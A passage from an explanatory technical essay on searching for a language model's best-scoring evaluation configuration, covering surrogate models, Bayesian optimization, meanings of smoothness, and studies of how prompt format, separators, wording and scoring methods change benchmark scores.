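# Smoothness assumptions and surrogate models in the search for a language model's best-scoring configuration

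## Configuration spaces, surrogate models and the meaning of smoothness

A language model's score on a test depends partly on how the tester runs the model. Evaluators choose a prompt, a scaffold (the code around a model that turns it into an agent), a set of tools, sampling settings such as the temperature, and sometimes a fine-tuning recipe. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. Elicitation is the search for a configuration in which the model performs a task as well as it can. There are usually far more possible configurations than anyone can afford to test, so some researchers fit a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the scores of untested configurations from the scores of tested ones. These predictions can only work if similar configurations score similarly in some sense. Researchers call this property smoothness, but they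 use the word for at least four different things.

Elicitation matters most in safety testing, where the highest reachable score counts for more than the typical one. If a tester tries one weak prompt and the model fails at a dangerous task, the tester has learned little about what a determined attacker could get the model to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and names prompts and tool access among the ways to raise performance after training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The code's examples include test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.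 In its own framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades, one developer promises much the same and adds multi-agent setups. Each item on these lists adds a dimension to the configuration space that a tester has to search.

### A running example with 20,280 configurations

Suppose an evaluator has a fairly small set of options. There are eight prompt templates, each with 0, 4 or 8 worked examples. The model can answer in a single call, work in a loop with tools, or plan and assign subtasks to other copies of itself. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, either by updating all its weights or by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank.

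| Part of the configuration | Distinct choices | Rows in a flat table |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: 8 templates × 3 numbers of worked examples | 24 | 24 |
| Scaffold: single call | 1 | 96 |
| Scaffold: tool loop, 3 step limits × self-check on or off × 3 tools on or off | 48 | 96 |
| Scaffold: planner, 2 or 4 workers × 3 tools on or off | 16 | 96 |
| No fine-tuning | 1 | 9 |
| LoRA: 3 ranks × 3 learning rates | 9 | 9 |
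| Full fine-tuning: 3 learning rates | 3 | 9 |

The scaffold rows add up to 65 distinct choices and the fine-tuning rows to 13, so the menu contains 24 × 65 × 13 = 20,280 configurations.

A spreadsheet with one column per setting gives a different count. Every row has a step limit, even when the scaffold is a single call with no steps to limit. Crossing all the columns yields 24 × 288 × 27 = 186,624 rows, most of them duplicates. A given prompt with a single call and no fine-tuning appears 864 times, each time with different values in columns that have no effect.

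The step limit, the number of workers, the tools and the LoRA rank are conditional parameters, which exist or have an effect only when another setting takes certain values. Engineers who optimize aircraft and rockets also deal with conditional parameters. For example, the number of stages in a rocket determines how many fuel types there are to choose. In *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints*, Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues (2025) measure this effect with an "imputation ratio", the size of the full cross-product divided by the number of valid designs. The ratio is 22.8 for their suborbital vehicle and 9.2 for the menu above.

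Because of the duplicates, a search that draws rows at random from the spreadsheet uses a third of its tests on single calls, which make up only 1 in 65 of the distinct configurations. Bussemaker and colleagues remove the duplicates by giving every inactive setting one fixed value. But drawing evenly from the distinct designs can almost entirely miss a simple kind. In one of their jet-engine problems, engines without a fan made up 0.02% of the discrete designs. To avoid this, they group designs by which settings are active and sample from each group.

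### What one test costs and how much it tells

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that evaluations for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardized comparison of agents, cost roughly $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run per pairing of scaffold and model. The median run on its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, cost $163. At that price, testing the 20,280 configurations would cost about $3.3 million, excluding the fine-tuning.

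Usage quotas can limit testing before money does. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) tuned a coding agent at JP Morgan. Its roughly 40 settings, most of them on/off switches, allow over a trillion combinations. One pass through their 89 tasks used about 1.5 million tokens from a budget of 2.2 million per working day, and they estimated a practical limit of around ten full tests a week. At that rate, testing every configuration on the menu of 20,280 would take 39 years.

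Running fewer tasks per configuration helps, but only to a limited extent. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The ranking of the agents changed little, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more. Predicted scores were less reliable, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the scaffold was new to the data. The reduced task set is therefore better suited to picking the better of two agents than to estimating how high the score can go, which requires accurate scores.

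Fewer tasks also mean more noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a larger pool of possible items. If a configuration passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points for 89 items and 3.2 points for 250. (Terminal-Bench 2.0, the suite that Sengupta and Wang used, has 89 tasks; 250 is a common size for a reasoning test.) A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is plus or minus 10.4 points for 89 items and 6.2 points for 250. At a pass rate of 20%, the standard errors fall to 4.2 and 2.5 points.

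Comparing two configurations is harder than measuring one, because both scores are noisy. With independent errors, the 95% margin on the difference is 14.7 points for 89 items and 8.8 for 250. Miller recommends comparing the two item by item on the same questions, since questions that are hard for one configuration tend to be hard for the other. If their item scores correlate at 0.5, the margins drop back to 10.4 and 6.2 points. A surrogate for the menu above has to learn from differences of this kind. A true gap of three points between two similar prompts is well below the noise floor, the size of difference that chance alone can produce.

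The binomial formula overstates the noise for an evaluator who cares only about these 89 tasks, because it counts variance from the choice of tasks as well as from the randomness of the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the randomness of the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. If the same share held here, the standard error for the 89 fixed tasks would be 4.3 points. Attempting each task five times would reduce it to 1.9 points but cost five times as much.

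Other factors increase the error. When items come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the true standard error can be three times the naive one in Miller's data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual normal-approximation intervals are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, as both tests here are. Public model comparisons can have this problem too. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed one that covered several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

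### Searching with a surrogate

Bayesian optimization chooses which configurations to test when time or money allows only a few tests. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes it as a loop. The evaluator tests a few configurations spread over the space, then fits a surrogate that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested configuration. An acquisition function combines these into one value for each candidate. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest value, refits the surrogate with the result included, and repeats until the allowed number of tests is reached. Frazier has in mind up to a few hundred tests, but prompt searches can have far fewer. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 per search, which would cover 0.15% of the configurations in the running example.

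The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, although random forests and Parzen estimators also work. A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores of all configurations as jointly normal. Before any test, each score has a mean m and a variance s². The kernel k(x, x′) gives the assumed covariance between the scores of configurations x and x′, and so determines how strongly they are correlated in the model.

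The case of one tested neighbour shows the whole mechanism. Suppose the neighbour scored y, with noise variance σ², and the kernel sets the correlation between its true score and that of an untested candidate at ρ. Write w = s² / (s² + σ²) for the share of the neighbour's variance that is signal. The candidate's predicted score and variance are then

predicted score = m + ρw(y − m)

variance = s²(1 − ρ²w).

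Suppose the evaluator expects scores around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the neighbour has passed 55% of 89 tasks. The noise in that result has a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which makes w about 0.78. A candidate with correlation 0.8 to the neighbour then has a predicted score of 49.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With correlation 0.2, the prediction is 42.3% and the standard deviation is 9.8 points, barely below the original 10. The estimate for the neighbour itself is 51.7%, lower than the 55% it scored, because part of that result was probably luck. With many tested configurations, the same calculation uses matrices, and *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives the full formulas.

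All of this depends on ρ, which comes from the kernel. For a numerical setting, a common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two values and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which scores stay correlated. Suppose the learning rate is measured on a logarithmic scale where a tenfold change is a distance of 1. The scores at two learning rates a factor of ten apart then have a correlation of 0.95 with a lengthscale of 3, 0.61 with a lengthscale of 1, and practically zero with a lengthscale of 0.3. Each setting can have its own lengthscale, and choosing a very long one amounts to assuming that the setting hardly affects the score.

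Evaluators seldom know the lengthscales beforehand, so they usually pick the values that make the observed scores most probable. Frazier warns that this can produce unreasonable estimates, with functions that vary too quickly or too slowly, and suggests adding a prior that favours sensible values. With 30 noisy tests and a dozen settings, the estimates will depend heavily on that prior.

The acquisition function has to balance promising candidates against uncertain ones. Srinivas and colleagues analyze the upper confidence bound, which is the predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the worked case above, a multiple of 2 gives the close candidate 63.5% and the distant one 62.0%, so the evaluator tests near the success. A multiple of 3 gives them 70.6% and 71.9%, so the evaluator explores by testing the distant one. With a multiple of zero, the evaluator always tests the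 candidate with the highest predicted score and tends to get stuck near an early lucky result. Expected improvement, the most widely used alternative, averages the amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

Pass rates don't fully fit the standard treatment, which assumes normal noise with constant variance, because the variance of a pass rate changes with the pass rate. Sengupta and Wang deal with this by giving the surrogate a separate noise variance for each test. The configuration space is a more serious problem. Boyne, Folch and colleagues (2025) point out in *BARK* that popular kernels such as the squared exponential take only continuous inputs, but almost nothing in the running example is continuous.

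### Four meanings of smoothness

The textbook meaning of smoothness is continuity, which Frazier lists among the properties that Bayesian optimization typically needs. Under continuity, a small enough change in a learning rate, for example, should change the score by as little as one likes. Lipschitz continuity is stricter, requiring that the difference between two scores never exceed a constant L times the distance between the configurations. This is still a weak assumption, and Srinivas and colleagues note that guarantees based on it alone degrade rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

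Continuity is an even weaker assumption when the set of configurations is finite, because every function on a finite set is continuous and is Lipschitz for some L. If the evaluator allows only three learning rates, any three scores are compatible with continuity. Continuity therefore can't justify using a surrogate over a finite set of prompt templates.

Most people seem to use "smooth" to mean that neighbouring configurations have similar scores. The correlation between scores, computed over all pairs of configurations a given distance apart, makes this precise. For unordered choices, the standard distance is the Hamming distance, the number of settings in which two configurations differ. Ruggedness is how quickly the correlation falls as the distance grows. Smoothness in this sense describes an average, so it can have exceptions. For example, one template out of eight may break the model's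 answer format while the other seven score within a point of each other.

A space can also be simple because its settings rarely interact. Suppose the scaffold is fixed as a planner with two workers and fine-tuning is left out, so that 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 configurations remain. If the score is a sum of main effects, the average effect of each setting on its own, then 13 numbers determine all 192 scores. Allowing every pair of settings to interact takes 57 numbers. The other 135 describe interactions among three or more settings, and a surrogate that can ignore them has far less to learn. Sengupta and Wang's kernel includes interactions between pairs of groups of settings but omits those among three or more groups, which they call a deliberate trade. They had seen at least one pairwise interaction cause a problem. A setting that shortened long tool outputs came before a cache, so the cache stored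 the shortened text and later steps worked from it.

Having few interactions and having similar neighbours are related properties, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose that switching on a code interpreter adds thirty points under every prompt. Neighbours on either side of that switch have very different scores, but the difference is perfectly predictable. If the score is a sum of the separate effects of the three tool switches, the correlation between configurations one switch apart, averaged over the switches, is always 1/3. Such a low correlation suggests a rugged landscape, yet four noise-free tests are enough to work out all eight scores. If instead the score depends only on whether an even number of tools is on, the correlation is −1 and main effects predict none of the variation in score.

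Theorists usually mean a fourth property by smoothness. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) defines a smooth function as one with a bounded norm in a kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the space of functions associated with that kernel. The norm is larger for functions that vary in ways the kernel makes improbable. For a finite set of configurations, the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f, where f is the list of scores measured from their mean and K is the matrix of kernel values, provided K has an inverse.

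An example with two configurations shows how the squared norm depends on the assumed correlation. Each score has a prior variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If both configurations score one unit above the mean, the squared norm is 1.1. If one scores a unit above and the other a unit below, it is 10. With a correlation of 0.2, the squared norms for the same two patterns are 1.7 and 2.5. Lowering the correlation changes the second pattern from very rough to fairly ordinary, even though the scores are the same.

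If the norm is at most B and the variances are 1, the scores of any two configurations with correlation ρ differ by at most B√(2(1 − ρ)). Proofs use this bound because it allows no exceptions. On a finite set of configurations with an invertible kernel matrix, every possible list of scores has a finite norm, so the assumption restricts the scores only through the value of B, which no evaluator observes. Lin and colleagues need such a bound for their theorem about prompt search and assume it for a finite set of prompts, under an idealized way of turning prompts into coordinates. The bound may well hold with a useful B, but the theorem is not evidence that it does.

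All of these notions except the count of interactions need a distance or a kernel, and a discrete space has neither until someone chooses one. Smoothness in these senses therefore depends on that choice. For example, a plot of the eight templates' scores may zigzag when the templates are numbered arbitrarily, but it rises steadily when they are numbered from worst to best.

The evaluator has enormous freedom in that choice. Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* that a kernel on a finite space is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per configuration and no negative eigenvalues. For the running example, such a matrix has about 206 million free entries, which would have to be learned from perhaps a few dozen tests, so the evaluator must impose structure. Doumont and colleagues show that most of this structure comes from assuming that the kernel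 is a product of one small kernel per setting and that every pair of different values within a setting is equally correlated. Under these assumptions, the kernel for the flat table's twelve columns needs only 13 numbers, although kernels built for conditional settings handle inactive columns more carefully.

These assumptions have consequences an evaluator may not want. Going from 0 to 4 worked examples counts as just as large a step as going from 0 to 8. This is easy to fix with an ordinary continuous kernel, because the number of examples has a natural distance. Templates have no such scale, and the equal-correlation rule treats a close paraphrase of a template as just as far from it as an unrelated template. A distance based on wording or meaning would put the paraphrase nearer, but whether that improves the predictions depends on whether paraphrases get similar scores.

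## The view that small prompt changes move scores unpredictably

A good deal of evidence suggests that similar prompts often get different scores. Two prompts with the same meaning and nearly the same text can score dozens of points apart, and it is hard to predict which will do better. If this is typical, testing one prompt tells us little about how its neighbours will score, and a kernel should assign neighbouring prompts a correlation ρ close to zero. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on prompt search, calls the surface of scores over formats "deceptively rugged", though it also reports that instructions with similar meanings tend to score similarly.

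### Formats with the same meaning

The usual starting point for this view is FormatSpread, a tool that Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* to measure how much a score depends on formatting that carries no meaning. They wrote a grammar in which a prompt format is a sequence of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the casing of the descriptors and the characters that join the fields, but it never changes the wording. In lists of options, it can also change the numbering style, the brackets around each number and the spacing before it. Separators that match in the original format have to change together, and further rules exclude layouts that no one would plausibly write.

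Sclar and colleagues ran experiments on 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed, so only the format varied. They scored answers by exact prefix matching, which checks whether the output begins with the right answer, and by probability ranking, which checks whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the other valid options.

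With ten random formats per task, the median spread (the best score minus the worst) was 7.5 points across models and numbers of worked examples. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points, and the largest on LLaMA-2-13B was 76. Ten formats give a lower bound on the full spread, so the team also searched 320 formats per task on two larger models. LLaMA-2-70B, with one worked example and probability ranking, had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, with prefix matching, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56, though a quarter of its tasks had spreads of 14.8 points or more.

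Atomic changes, which alter a single element of the format, give stronger evidence against smoothness than the wide spread over 320 formats, which could also arise if the score drifted gradually across the space. Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 atomic changes on each of the 53 tasks. Under prefix matching, 24% of them moved accuracy by at least five points, and under probability ranking 11% did. In the most extreme example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on a stereotype-classification task from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking. One of their prefix-matching examples uses the same pair of formats, but there removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%.

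Results from another model are little help either. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An evaluator who had tested the formats thoroughly on LLaMA-2-7B would have learned very little about which to use on LLaMA-2-13B.

### Which elements predict the score

Some elements of a format did affect scores on their own. Sclar and colleagues scored 500 random formats on 250 items each, for 31 tasks on LLaMA-2-7B, and grouped the scores by the value of one element at a time. They counted two values as weakly different if the middle halves of their score distributions did not overlap, and as strongly different if those ranges still did not overlap after extending each at both ends by one and a half times its width.

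| Element of the format | Tasks with a weak difference | Tasks with a strong difference |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering style (1, A, I and so on) | 45% | 10% |
| Separator between descriptor and text | 43% | 22% |
| Characters that join the fields | 29% | 1% |
| Casing of the descriptor | 3% | 0% |
| Spacing before an item number | 0% | 0% |
| Brackets around an item number | 0% | 0% |

Numbering style and separators have visible main effects on a little under half of the tasks. This count is generous, since a task qualifies if just one pair of separators has clearly different scores. Casing, spacing and brackets predict almost nothing on their own, although Sclar and colleagues note that scores can still vary a lot with them. This pattern would arise if these elements mattered mainly through interactions, with capital letters helping in one format and hurting in another. A surrogate with only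 main effects could learn something about separators but almost nothing about casing.

FormatSpread's search method doesn't use even these regularities. It treats each format as a separate arm of a bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a Beta distribution over each format's accuracy. In every round it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on another batch of items and updates only that format's distribution. All formats start with the same distribution, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 50%, the starting distribution is Beta(5, 5), which has the same weight as results from ten items. Updating each format separately amounts to setting ρ to zero in the Gaussian-process formulas.

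This works well when a test item takes little time and money to run. With 320 formats and 51,200 single-item evaluations, an average of 160 per format, the search came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally came within four. A full search on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task. The same number of evaluations would be 575 passes through the 89-task coding suite that Sengupta and Wang used, which would take more than a year at their limit of ten passes a week. If neighbouring configurations really are unrelated, this search suits the space but is impractical for evaluating agents.

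### The monotonicity test

Sclar and colleagues also tested smoothness directly. For each of 24 tasks, they sampled 300 triples of formats in which one atomic change turns the first format into the second and another turns the second into the third. They measured each format's accuracy on 250 items with prefix matching. They argued that in a smooth space, accuracy should often rise twice or fall twice along a triple. It did so in 32.4% of triples on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, close to the 33.3% expected for three different numbers in random order. They concluded that search methods that move from neighbour to neighbour, such as simulated annealing, may not work on formats.

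The result looks decisive, but its meaning depends on what share a smooth space would produce. Let d₁ be the change in score from the first format to the second, and d₂ the change from the second to the third. A triple is monotonic when d₁ and d₂ have the same sign. Suppose the three scores are jointly normal with equal means, and the two changes have equal variances and a correlation of r. Then d₁ and d₂ behave like the positions of a random point in the plane, measured along two directions that meet at an angle θ with cos θ = r. Each change is positive on one half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ. An equal wedge on the opposite side contains the cases where both changes are negative. Together the wedges take up a share of the full circle equal to

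monotonic share = 2(π − θ) / 2π = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

*Analytical representation of Gaussian processes in the A-T plane* (2019), a paper on time series, gives an equivalent formula for three successive rising values.

If the three scores are unrelated, the middle one enters d₁ with a plus sign and d₂ with a minus sign, so r is −1/2 and the share is exactly 1/3, which agrees with the shuffling argument. In a purely additive space, where each element contributes a fixed amount, changes to two different elements have unrelated effects, so r is zero and the share is 1/2. For triples that change the same element twice, the share is again 1/3. If these make up a fifth of all triples, the overall share in an additive space is 46.7%.

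A monotonic share close to 1 would require r close to 1, so that whenever one random edit helped, the next would almost certainly help too. Even a perfectly additive space can't behave like this, because random edits have no common direction. A kernel of the kind described earlier, which multiplies the correlations of separate settings, gives similar figures. If formats one change apart have correlation c and formats two changes apart have correlation c², then r = −(1 − c)/2. The monotonic share is then 48.4% for c = 0.9 and 42.0% for c = 0.5. For spaces like these, the share can range only from a third to about a half.

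Measurement noise narrows the range further. Suppose the space is additive, the true effects of atomic changes have a standard deviation of τ, and each measured accuracy has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The error in the middle score pushes d₁ and d₂ in opposite directions, so

r = −σ² / (τ² + 2σ²).

With 250 items and an accuracy of 50%, σ is 3.2 points, as before. Sclar and colleagues used the same items for every format, which lowers the effective σ to 2.2 points if item scores again correlate at 0.5. The table gives the monotonic share for an additive space at both values of σ, excluding triples that change one element twice.

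| Standard deviation of true effects (τ) | Share with σ = 3.2 | Share with σ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 47.3% | 48.6% |
| 5 points | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| 3 points | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| 2 points | 36.3% | 38.4% |
| 1 point | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The test used 7,200 triples, enough to separate most of these rows. If the triples are independent, each reported share has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the upper ends of the 95% intervals are 33.9% and 35.2%. An additive space with typical effects of three points or more would have given a clearly higher share. Even if a few changes had large effects and four in five had none, an additive space would give about 39%. The two main remaining possibilities are that neighbouring formats have nearly unrelated scores or that the additive effects are only about a point in size. The second is hard to reconcile with a quarter of atomic changes moving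 the score by five points or more, unless chance produced many of those gaps.

Tied scores weaken the result somewhat. Accuracies on 250 items are multiples of 0.4 points, so two formats sometimes get the same score. Sclar and colleagues' strict definition of a monotonic triple excludes any triple with a tie, but the 33.3% benchmark assumes no ties. Two formats with no real difference and σ = 3.2 would tie in about 4% of comparisons, so roughly a tenth of triples would contain a tie. That would lower the chance level to about 30%, around three points below the observed shares. The test is good evidence against a space with large additive effects, but it could easily have missed weak ones.

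Another kind of experiment suggests that the space has many separate peaks. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a search that improves a prompt by deleting pieces of it one at a time. The final score depended on the order in which the search tried the deletions, and that order would have mattered much less if the space had only one peak.

### One character in newer models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested whether better training since LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 has removed the problem, using an even smaller prompt change. They kept the questions and worked examples fixed and varied only the character separating the examples, trying 30 characters such as the comma, the hash sign and the line break. Their main tests were MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam over many subjects, ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and CommonsenseQA.

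| Model | Best on MMLU | Mean | Worst | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 39.8% | 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 49.7% | 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% | 73.7% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 69.3% | 33.0% | 45.6 | – |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain these gaps. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Qwen 2.5 7B's score varied by 23.5 points on MMLU but by only 1.8 on ARC-Challenge, which is small enough to be chance. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. On CommonsenseQA, the 70B Llama's score varied by 40 points and the 8B model's by 29.

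For elicitation, the gap between the mean and the best score matters more than the full spread. This gap ranges from 6.6 points for the larger Llama to 16.8 for Gemma. GPT-4o has by far the widest spread, but its best character scores only 9.3 points above its mean. More than half of the variance in its scores comes from a single bad character, the question mark, which an evaluator could learn to avoid after one test.

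The results also contain some regularities that a surrogate could use. Su and colleagues found that the line break and the exclamation mark worked well across the three open model families and the three tests, while the question mark was the worst choice on MMLU for both Gemma and GPT-4o. They also found a strong interaction, in which adding a line that names the separator raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. A surrogate fitted to prompts without that line would mispredict scores for prompts that include it.

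*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a broader experiment, comparing five ways of requesting an answer format across seven tasks and four instruction-tuned models, with 140,000 generations in total. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the scoring program could parse the answers. Critics of the view that small prompt changes move scores unpredictably give this parsing problem much more weight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that safety studies try reasonable changes of format before treating a score as independent of the test protocol.

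### Changes of wording

Wording is closer than formatting to what an evaluator varies during elicitation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied human-written templates that differ in phrasing and structure, with 4 to 15 per dataset. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned in several ways and tested on 11 datasets not used in the fine-tuning. The score was the overlap between the generated answer and the reference. The gap between the best and worst templates was 34% of the average score on Llama 3.1 8B and 57% on Llama 3.2 1B.

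Sadrieh's main finding is that the best template usually depends on the question. Suppose a test has two templates, and each gives the right answer on the half of the questions where the other fails. Both score 50%, so a comparison of overall scores shows no sensitivity at all, although the choice of template decides every single answer. Sadrieh measures this with an interaction fraction,

1 − (gap between the best and worst template over the whole dataset) / (average gap on a single question).

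The fraction is 1 in the example and would be 0 if the same templates were best and worst on every question. It averaged 54% across models and datasets. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on WiC, a test of word meanings. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly throughout. The fraction was lower in the larger models, with 53% compared with 57% for Llama and 41% compared with 66% for Qwen.

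These figures don't imply that 54% of the variation in overall scores is unpredictable. A surrogate usually predicts the average over a whole test, and interactions between templates and questions partly cancel in an average. The measure also counts questions near the limit of the model's ability. If the model gets such a question right under some templates and wrong under others, more or less at random, the gap on that question is as large as it can be, even if no template suits it especially well. On a test of only 89 or 250 items, however, answers that flip in different directions don't fully cancel, and the remaining variation acts like the noise σ in the monotonicity calculation, even when the model's output is deterministic. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous task may also need a different prompt from the one with the best average.

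In medicine, a change in performance caused by wording could do direct harm. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models on 100 samples from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The study replaced medical terms with synonyms in one set of prompts and rearranged or rephrased the sentences in another. Responses became less similar to the reference answers, fewer were valid and fewer followed instructions, with these measures falling by roughly two to eight points. GPT-3.5, for example, gave valid responses 99.2% of the time on the original prompts, 96.1% after synonym changes and 94.2% after rephrasing.

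Alkaeed warns in the abstract that rewording can change clinical advice, and gives an example in which rearranging the prompt changes a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs. The measured effects are much more modest, and the study adds little to the case that small changes produce large swings. With 100 samples, the five-point fall in GPT-3.5's valid responses is at the edge of what chance could produce, and a valid response isn't necessarily correct. Some of the changes also affected meaning, such as a listed synonym replacement that turns "auscultation" (listening to a patient's chest) into "stethoscope".

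Wording still affects some of the most recent models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that score recorded trajectories against a written instruction, changing only the instruction's wording. Explicit reasoning made Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to paraphrase and GPT-5.1 less sensitive. Larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive. The scores are rewards for a trajectory, not accuracies on a task, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to capability tests. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that scale or reasoning will reliably make scores vary more smoothly with the prompt.

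### What happens inside the model

A language model is a continuous function of the numerical vectors that represent its input, but a tiny change of text can still have a large effect. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) offer an explanation based on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. They studied 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They combined 12 prompt templates of the same meaning with 500 items from each dataset and measured the log-probability of the correct next token.

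Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two such prompts at some layer. If they are close together, a linear approximation gives approximately

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the hidden state. The second factor is the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning. Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If it had shrunk from layer to layer, the outputs would have been forced to agree. The gradient fell across the layers, but too slowly to keep the bound small.

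A large upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't show that one occurs, and the linear approximation is doubtful at a distance of 70. Liu and Chu therefore also intervened directly. They overwrote one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other's and let the model continue. On Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability without the intervention was 2.49, which means one prompt gave the correct token about 12 times the probability the other did. The difference fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters, where the ratio is about 2. Some fall is unsurprising, because a late overwrite leaves few layers in which the hidden states can diverge again. The experiment supports the claim that the divergence passes through the hidden states, but it doesn't explain why training leaves them so far apart.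 It also measures probabilities, and a model can give the correct option a much lower probability and still choose it.

Liu and Chu's comparison of different kinds of edit may matter most for a surrogate. On most models and datasets, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by small changes of spacing, casing and punctuation. Replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way models split text into tokens, since a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces while a synonym leaves most tokens intact. A kernel based on the number of changed characters would reverse this order for these models, because it would treat a typing error as a smaller change than a synonym and assign it a higher correlation.

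## The view that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring and noise

Some researchers accept that measured scores vary widely across prompts but doubt that the models' abilities do. They argue that a new prompt often changes only the form of an answer, that a rigid scoring program then marks correct answers wrong, and that chance differences between runs add to the variation. Both scoring methods that Sclar and colleagues used with FormatSpread, exact prefix matching and probability ranking, are rigid in this sense. If these researchers are right, similar prompts may have similar true scores, and a surrogate could predict them once the evaluator fixes the scoring.

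### An unchanged answer scored wrong

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view, and two of its prompt templates show how scoring error can arise. Both present a question with four lettered options. One ends with "Response:", while the other requires a sentence beginning "I have chosen option". The scoring program uses probability ranking, also called log-likelihood scoring. It ignores the text the model writes and takes as the answer whichever of the letters A to D is most probable as the first token of the reply.

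Suppose the right answer is C and the model knows it. With invented but plausible probabilities, the two templates give these results:

| | Template ending in "Response:" | Template asking for a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I" | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "A" | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Probability of "B" | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "C" | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Probability of "D" | 0.03 | 0.001 |
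| What the model writes | C | I have chosen option C |
| What the program records | C, correct | A, wrong |

Under the second template, the model is almost certain to begin with "I", and the tiny probabilities left for the letters are only weakly related to the answer it would give. If this happened on every question, measured accuracy would fall to about 25%, as with random guessing among four options.

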